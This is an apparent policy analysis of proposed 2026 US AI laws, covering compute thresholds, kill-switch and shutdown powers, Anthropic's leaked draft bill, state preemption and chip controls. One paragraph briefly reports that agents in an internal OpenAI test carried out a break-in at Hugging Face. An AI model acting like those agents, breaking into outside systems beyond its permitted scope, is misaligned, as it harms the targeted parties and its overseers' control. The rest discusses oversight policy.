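Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. If the commerce secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe, he could order a developer not to train, deploy or internally use a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. He could renew a final order only by making a new finding.

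The spending thresholds in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) cover some companies that California's revenue threshold would miss, but Safe Superintelligence would stay in the lowest tier as long as it sold nothing. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Since developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, more followers could build dangerous models without crossing the thresholds. The bill handles modified models better because it counts the compute of the original training run as well as later changes, so a small firm that fine-tuned a strong open-weight model could have to report on it.

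The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but as written it would probably not have covered that attack. The agents involved were part of an internal test and mostly ran on an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes structured testing.

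In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let a regulator cap both capabilities and the inputs to training.

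Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump could veto a bill that slowed the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. The public may add pressure, since 64% of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, AP reported.

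### Capture and fixed costs

Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the largest companies are shaping regulation to suit themselves. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He has also compared the testing body that Hassabis proposed to the American offices where drivers queue for licences, calling it a "DMV for AI" in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

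How heavily fixed compliance costs fall on smaller developers depends on where the law sets its threshold. Suppose that a framework, an audit and the necessary staff cost $10 million a year. A developer that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would spend 60% of its revenue on them, but only 3% of its AI budget. A developer that only just qualified as very large would spend 0.6% of its revenue and 0.3% of its AI budget, though its duties would cost more than $10 million. Compliance would be a real burden for a start-up that spent a billion dollars on AI before it had many customers, but it is unlikely to keep the company out of the market. A developer with a small budget would only have to file reports.

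Sacks has a stronger case about the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers only companies that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps those conditions, most start-ups would be exempt for years.

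Companies sometimes capture the bodies that write technical rules. In 1980 steel producers recruited people to attend the National Fire Protection Association's annual meeting and vote to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of the National Electrical Code. They won by four votes. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the steel producers' actions. An AI standards body run by the leading laboratories could exclude open-weight developers in the same way, for example by requiring a safeguard that only a hosted model can have. Independent members and a regulator with the final decision would reduce that risk.

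The American Conservative's charge that Amodei wants a cartel also has some basis, since any rule that slows everyone protects whoever is ahead. But a law differs from a cartel in that Congress can amend it and courts can review it. Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait would also apply to the leaders and leave smaller followers free to catch up, which makes it poorly suited to suppressing competition. Lawmakers would face a difficult choice in setting the threshold, because lowering it to cover more free-riders would also burden small companies that pose no danger.

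### The risk of a weak law

Some supporters of regulation worry that the industry will get a weak law that blocks stronger ones. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government stop a model only if it foreseeably threatened an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could have acted. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

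Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, said Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The government's June directive against Anthropic's own models shows why, because officials issued it without a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for a federal floor instead in an essay.

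The FRONTIER Act has changed in the same direction. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, proposed preempting only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A federal minimum that states can exceed protects the public better if Congress chooses a weak standard, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

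Mowshowitz doubts that required tests and audits would have much force, because the major laboratories already test their models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency that would also enforce rules on competition and data. They criticise the administration for restricting models with export controls that officials imposed and then lifted through informal negotiation. An agency with its own staff and published procedures would give outsiders a clearer idea of what conduct would get a model blocked.

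### Foreign developers and published weights

An American law can cover a foreign company that does business in the United States. The FRONTIER Act applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese developer with American customers. But American regulators cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing without China's permission, and they would struggle to collect fines from a company with no assets in the United States.

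Control over access to the American market gives the government stronger leverage over foreign developers. The Food and Drug Administration cannot order a foreign factory to improve its methods, but it can inspect the factory and keep its drugs out of the country if the factory refuses. Congress could similarly forbid cloud companies from hosting a model unless its developer had passed an independent test. A law would also spare the cloud companies the antitrust risk of agreeing on such a ban themselves.

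Regulators can do very little about weights that are already public, since a suspension order or a kill switch works only on machines that the developer controls. Law can do more just before the weights are published. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification" of a model, which would require a new risk report. The report alone would not stop the release, but the commerce secretary could block it if he found an imminent risk.

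Chip controls affect foreign developers before they have a model to publish. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Enforcement depends on the administration, which by May had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Controls slow Chinese developers down but give them no reason to be more careful with the chips they have.

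A treaty could lead to legal limits on developers that stay out of industry agreements. On 30 November Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. A principle that general would require little of anyone. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a stronger design. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

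Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to those chemicals, because every frontier developer needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them. If the United States and its allies sold chips only to countries that accepted inspections and limits on the pace of AI development, access to chips would become a club benefit. This would require China to trust the offer and Washington to accept a smaller lead in return for inspections. The American controls in force at the end of 2026 come with no such offer, so China cannot get the chips by making its developers more careful.
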